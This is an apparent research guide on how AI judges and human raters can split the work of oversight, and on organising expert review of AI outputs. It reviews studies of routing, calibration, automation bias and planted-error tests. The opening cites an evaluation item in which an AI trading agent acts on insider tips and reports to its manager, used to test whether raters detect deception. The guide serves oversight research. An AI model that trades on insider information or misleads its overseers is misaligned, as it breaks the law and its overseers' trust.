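In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Claude Sonnet's suggestions favoured the opposite answer, and all three raters who saw them called the report deceptive. The AI's confidence was low, so a router would have sent this case to people, who would have corrected the mistake only if they had not seen the suggestions.

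These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and there is no record that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. They also used a different AI for each form of help, which makes it impossible to tell whether the method or the model mattered more.

Poor advice may explain some of the decline. The AIs could search the web when they answered factual and cultural questions on their own, but not when they helped raters. People's accuracy on the factual questions was 26.3 points lower with suggested answers than without them. The lack of search cannot explain all of the decline, because people with help also missed more of the dangerous robot tasks. Without help, they recognised 89.7% of the tasks with detailed dangerous plans, compared with 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

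Xu and colleagues showed raters two suggested answers, but only on questions where the AI had low confidence. Raters improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The suggestions did not clearly harm raters' judgement, but they did not reliably help raters correct the AI either.

### Why the two studies reached different results

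| | Jain and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking one sentence against web sources | Eight tasks, including deception, safety and users' preferences |
| People's access to search | Yes | Unknown for most tasks, forbidden for one |
| AI's access to search | Yes | Only on factual and cultural questions |
| Agreement score | About 33 attempts | Five attempts |
| Threshold | Chosen on the test sentences | Chosen on separate items |
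| Raters per item | Five or six | Three |
| Help | Evidence without a verdict | Suggested answers, or smaller questions with answers filled in |

The task probably explains much of the difference. When an AI checks a fact and finds weak or conflicting sources, its attempts are likely to disagree, and its confidence falls. A rater can then look for a better source. But if the AI misunderstands what makes a report deceptive, it may make the same mistake every time, and searching the web won't settle the question. Shi and colleagues' results support this explanation, because routing had one of its clearest successes on factual questions.

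Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, also differed. In the DeepMind study, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, and the AI judged about 92% of sentences above the threshold correctly. In the larger study, Claude Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's had an AUROC of 0.68.

Shi and colleagues adjusted the scores to match accuracy across all tasks combined, but within a single dataset the scores were still wrong by an average of 14 to 18 points. A score of 80% could therefore correspond to quite different levels of accuracy on a deception task and a factual one. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task might help, although Xu and colleagues gained very little from doing so.

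The raters were more alike. Both studies recruited people through the website Prolific, but Shi and colleagues used its pool of people who do AI tasks. Jain and colleagues got more accurate human verdicts from larger panels, and their later raters also had practice at a single task. Neither study shows what subject experts would add. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI help than other people, so these results may not carry over to experts.

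The two studies also tested different kinds of help. Jain and colleagues got their best result by withholding the AI's conclusions, while both methods in the larger study showed raters answers from the AI. Nobody has tested whether showing people only the evidence would preserve their corrections on tasks such as detecting deception, where what counts as evidence is less clear.

### What to measure before dividing the work

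A developer can test a proposed split by having the AI and the raters separately judge every output in a set with known answers. The most important measurements are how often people are right when the AI is wrong, how often they are right when the AI is right, and how much their mistakes overlap.

Let p be the share of outputs the AI judges correctly, u people's accuracy on the AI's errors, and v their accuracy on its correct answers. Compared with using the AI alone, a perfect router would add

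(1 − p)u

Compared with using people alone, it would add p(1 − v). Routing can improve on the better single judge by at most the smaller of the two gains.

The developer can measure how much people's mistakes overlap with the AI's by comparing u, people's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, with their accuracy on all items. The two would be equal if people and the AI made unrelated mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those the AI got wrong, so people and the AI found many of the same items hard.

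Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether help is worth having, as the next example shows. An AI gets 850 of 1,000 outputs right. It sends 200 of the 1,000 to raters, including 80 that it got wrong. The example assumes that raters' accuracy on the AI's errors doesn't depend on whether the AI was confident, and that the same is true of their accuracy on its correct answers.

| | Raters without help | Raters with help |
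|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's errors | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the AI's correct answers | 90% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy if they judged everything | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| AI errors they fix among the 200 | 32 | 16 |
| Right answers they spoil among the 200 | 12 | 6 |
| Accuracy with routing | 87% | 86% |

The help makes raters more accurate overall but halves the gain from routing, from 20 additional right verdicts to 10.

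Raters' accuracy will vary with the AI's confidence, so the developer should measure it separately at each confidence level and for each kind of task. The test should include outputs on which the AI is very confident, because routing would otherwise keep raters from seeing any mistakes in them. The developer should also choose the confidence threshold for routing on one set of outputs and test it on another.

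A comparison between assisted and unassisted raters is fair only if both conditions have the same number of raters per output. Shi and colleagues at first had about seven answers per factual question from unassisted people and three from assisted ones. The larger panel was more accurate, which made help look worse than it was. On the cultural questions, their software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers from people who worked through the smaller questions. This difference in discarded answers accounted for most of the apparent benefit of that form of help.

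A split that works may stop working when raters gain practice or the developer updates the AI. To detect this, the developer can keep sending a small random sample of outputs to both the AI and unassisted raters, including outputs that the router would normally leave to the AI. If the AI starts judging the low-confidence outputs better than people do, the developer can lower the threshold so that raters receive fewer of them.

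## Organising expert review of finished outputs

Some outputs are too long and specialised for a single verdict. A legal memo might state the law correctly, cite a case that does not exist and leave out a filing deadline. An organisation that wants experts to approve, correct or reject such work could follow these steps:

1. Split the output into separate claims, and list anything important that is missing.
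2. Mark the claims that someone can check with a test, a source or a formal proof, and check them that way.
3. Send the remaining claims to specialists in the matching field.
4. Have each specialist record a judgement before seeing an AI's verdict.
5. Spend more time on claims that would do more harm if they were wrong.
6. Reject the output as uncheckable if it depends on a claim that nobody can support.

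The evidence for these steps is uneven, and most of it comes from medicine and software.

### Splitting the output into claims

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of medical advice from 100 cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for help. They listed the actions a physician might take in each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions for benefit and harm. For actions that counted as appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Experts can apparently judge individual actions fairly consistently, but the researchers did not compare this with how consistently they judge whole plans.

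A reviewer who only goes through an output claim by claim will miss what it leaves out. Across the 24 AI systems in Wu and colleagues' main analysis, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. They could count these because they had compiled a list of possible actions for each case from the suggestions of eight AI models. More simply, an organisation can ask a specialist to write down what a good answer should contain before reading the output.

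The researchers also ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians wrote plans for these cases. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians often left out good recommendations the AI had given them, and they still scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. This suggests that reviewers should record a decision on every item, although nobody in the trial tried that.

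### What a proof checker leaves for people

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need nearly 14 years to read them all.

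A Lean proof can save much of that time. The proof checker verifies that a formal statement follows from its assumptions and definitions, but a reader still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims.

Suppose a manuscript claims that A is never smaller than B, where both are whole numbers. The formal version might say that A − B is at least 0, which looks equivalent but isn't in Lean. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so the formal statement is true for any A and B. Lean would therefore accept a proof of it even if the manuscript's claim were false. Similarly, a theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove but establishes nothing.

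A smaller release in August 2026 shows where such mismatches could arise. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people worked with a model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs did not contain "sorry", which marks a missing step in Lean. Its absence rules out gaps in the formal proofs, but a mathematician still has to compare each formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the manuscript.

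Manuscripts without a formal proof need a full reading. OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems to a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. An organisation with too few mathematicians could therefore assign some of them to check formal statements, and reserve full readings, which are slower, for results that have no formal proof and that other work will depend on.

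### Checking claims against sources

Many claims in a diagnosis or legal memo have a source, though most have no formal proof. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well physicians use cited sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the texts it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

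The sources were informative. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer could mislead physicians. Those who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA's mistake.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign sources at random, so the wrong answers that sources appeared to support may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, a reviewer should check that a source mentions the right disease and applies to the particular case, including the patient's age and condition.

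The study's counts also imply that CORA's own answer was right in 87.5% of these decisions. The physicians improved a great deal with its help but would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

### Matching specialists to claims

An expert reviewer can still lack the knowledge needed to check a particular claim. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos. One video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters accepted its explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they did not know enough about the subject to judge. An AI judge caught the mistake, and a biologist probably would have too.

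In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) matched reviewers more closely to the work. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

One question was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tested six signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. He gave the agent's paper 1 out of 6, and the other paper's reviewer gave that paper 2. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and engineering but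 rejected the papers.

AI reviewers had already raised many of these flaws, including the one Nguyen objected to. But they listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The human reviewers mainly added a judgement about which flaws were fatal. This doesn't show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer who rejected everything would have done just as well.

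The human reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often such work fails. The rejections are still fairly credible, because the reviewers identified specific faults and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews for others to check. A stronger test would mix AI-written papers with human-written ones and hide who wrote them.

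### How professionals respond to wrong advice

A specialist with the right expertise may still accept a wrong answer because it came from a machine. Researchers measure this automation bias by giving professionals wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%, so experience helped but did not make review reliable.

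Physicians who use language models face the same problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial of how flawed ChatGPT advice affects their diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, as about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received some suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors, and scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. The physicians' training did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped at all.

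Warnings about specific cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who also had AI training. They received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

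By contrast, adding the AI's own confidence score did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Ratings from other models may be more useful, but tests with planted errors overstate their value, because AI models often make the same natural mistakes but are unlikely to share an error that a researcher inserted.

Automation bias does little harm overall when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI help. Only 0.6% of readings became less accurate after AI help. However, the AI was wrong in just 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its mistake in 12 of those 120. An organisation should therefore also measure harm as a share of the AI's wrong outputs, because a low overall figure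 may not hold on harder cases, where the AI makes more mistakes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or override it. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. An organisation should not assume that awareness of automation bias is enough, given how trained physicians responded to flawed advice.

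### How many planted errors experts caught

Dong and colleagues measured how well experts catch wrong scores from EduPanel, their AI judge for teaching videos. The 12 experts first rated each video alone on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed with each. They could also change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the scores but didn't tell them that some were deliberately false.

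The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of EduPanel's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, 55% of those that were four points off compared with 29% of those that were two points off.

At these rates, an expert's disagreement is a useful warning but doesn't prove that the AI score is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, an expert would flag 22 wrong scores and 95 right ones, so only about one flag in five would point to a real error. The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They changed their own scores in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where EduPanel was right. An organisation should therefore send disagreements to a second reviewer instead of relying on the first expert to correct errors.

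The catch rate is a rough estimate because it depends on 26 planted errors in 12 videos. If the experts tended to catch the same errors, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. The researchers also removed errors that experts could not verify from the video alone, so natural errors might be harder to catch.

The study provides weaker evidence that EduPanel made the experts more accurate. Their average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, but the one researcher who set those scores had seen EduPanel's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' first ratings. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Agreement among the experts also rose. The researchers consider this further evidence that EduPanel helped,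 but agreement would have risen too if the experts had simply moved towards the same AI scores.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

The main reason to have experts judge an output before seeing an AI's review is that the review can narrow their attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted problems. Each developer reviewed one program without help and another starting from a review by GPT-4. With GPT-4's review, they mostly looked at the places it mentioned and kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found a larger number of minor problems than they did without help, but not of serious ones.

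People and AI can find different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's comments on 240 proposed code changes with those of human reviewers. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments were meaningful. A reviewer who checked only ChatGPT's list would miss most of what people usually find. If several reviewers start from the same list, their votes will also be less independent.

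Reading order also affects opinions outside expert work. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion.

However, judging first does not always lead to better final answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. The group that saw it first scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first scored about nine points higher. The AI was usually right, scoring about as well alone as either group, so physicians gained little by resisting its influence. The trial provides much less evidence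 about what happens when the AI is wrong.

Recording a first judgement doesn't prevent automation bias either. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all written down an answer before they abandoned it for CORA's. The record still lets an organisation count how often the AI's advice corrects an expert and how often it misleads one. The AI should also judge without seeing the expert's answer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, but transcripts suggested that seeing the physician's answer influenced it.

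### Time limits and rejection

Expert reviewers should not be given less time because they have AI help. Tufano and colleagues gave developers a list of every problem planted in a program and told them that an AI had written the list. The developers saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer to close on average.

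Time pressure can also make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI help. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. A time limit did not make this more common, but it left the mistaken estimates further from the truth.

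An organisation can divide reviewers' time by estimating how much harm each check would prevent:

chance the claim is wrong × chance the reviewer catches the error × cost of the error

Suppose a legal memo gives a filing deadline that has a 2% chance of being wrong, and missing the real deadline would cost £500,000. If the reviewer would catch 80% of such errors, the check is worth £8,000 on average. Checking a page reference with a 20% chance of being wrong is worth at most £10 if the error would cost £50. These figures are guesses, but using them keeps reviewers from spending more time on page references than on the deadline.

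Some claims will not have been adequately checked when the review time runs out. The organisation should decide in advance which of these are serious enough to block approval, because a reviewer under pressure may otherwise approve whatever they have failed to disprove. Unclear writing can also be grounds for rejection. Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to make their papers more accessible, but one reviewer still found the final text so dense and hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

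Rejecting an output because reviewers cannot check it can be unsafe. When Wu and colleagues calculated what would happen if physicians did nothing, they found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any AI model they tested. A rejected diagnosis should therefore go to someone who can see the patient or order the missing test. Reviewers should also record "wrong" and "uncheckable" as separate verdicts, since a wrong output needs correcting while an uncheckable one needs more evidence or another specialist.

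### Testing the whole review

An organisation can follow every step and still end up with worse outputs, so it should test the procedure as a whole:

1. Plant errors in some outputs, including omissions, and mix them with outputs known to be right. Count the errors reviewers catch and the right outputs they reject, and remove the planted errors before anyone uses the work.
2. Take a separate set of ordinary outputs and randomly assign each one to review or no review.
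3. Ask better-placed judges, with more time or deeper knowledge, to score the final versions without knowing which ones had a review. Delete comments and tracked changes that would give this away.
4. Have the judges also score the original versions of the reviewed outputs, again without labels. Count the wrong outputs that reviewers fixed and the right ones they spoiled.

Suppose reviewers review 200 outputs, of which 160 are right. They fix 14 of the 40 wrong ones and introduce errors into 6 of the right ones, which raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. At those rates, review would stop raising accuracy once the AI was right about 90% of the time.

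The gain could also be luck. If fixing and spoiling an output were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain, the organisation would need to score about 490 outputs both before and after review. If it compared only the final versions from separate groups, it would need about 1,440 outputs in each.

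The group without review is still useful, because review has effects that do not appear in the text. It delays the work, and people may read an output less carefully if they think an expert has already checked it. To measure these effects, the organisation can compare the groups on outcomes such as complaints, missed deadlines or corrections after release. Releasing high-stakes work without review may be unsafe. In that case, the organisation could randomly assign outputs to its usual review or the new procedure, which would show whether the new procedure is better but not whether either is better than no review.
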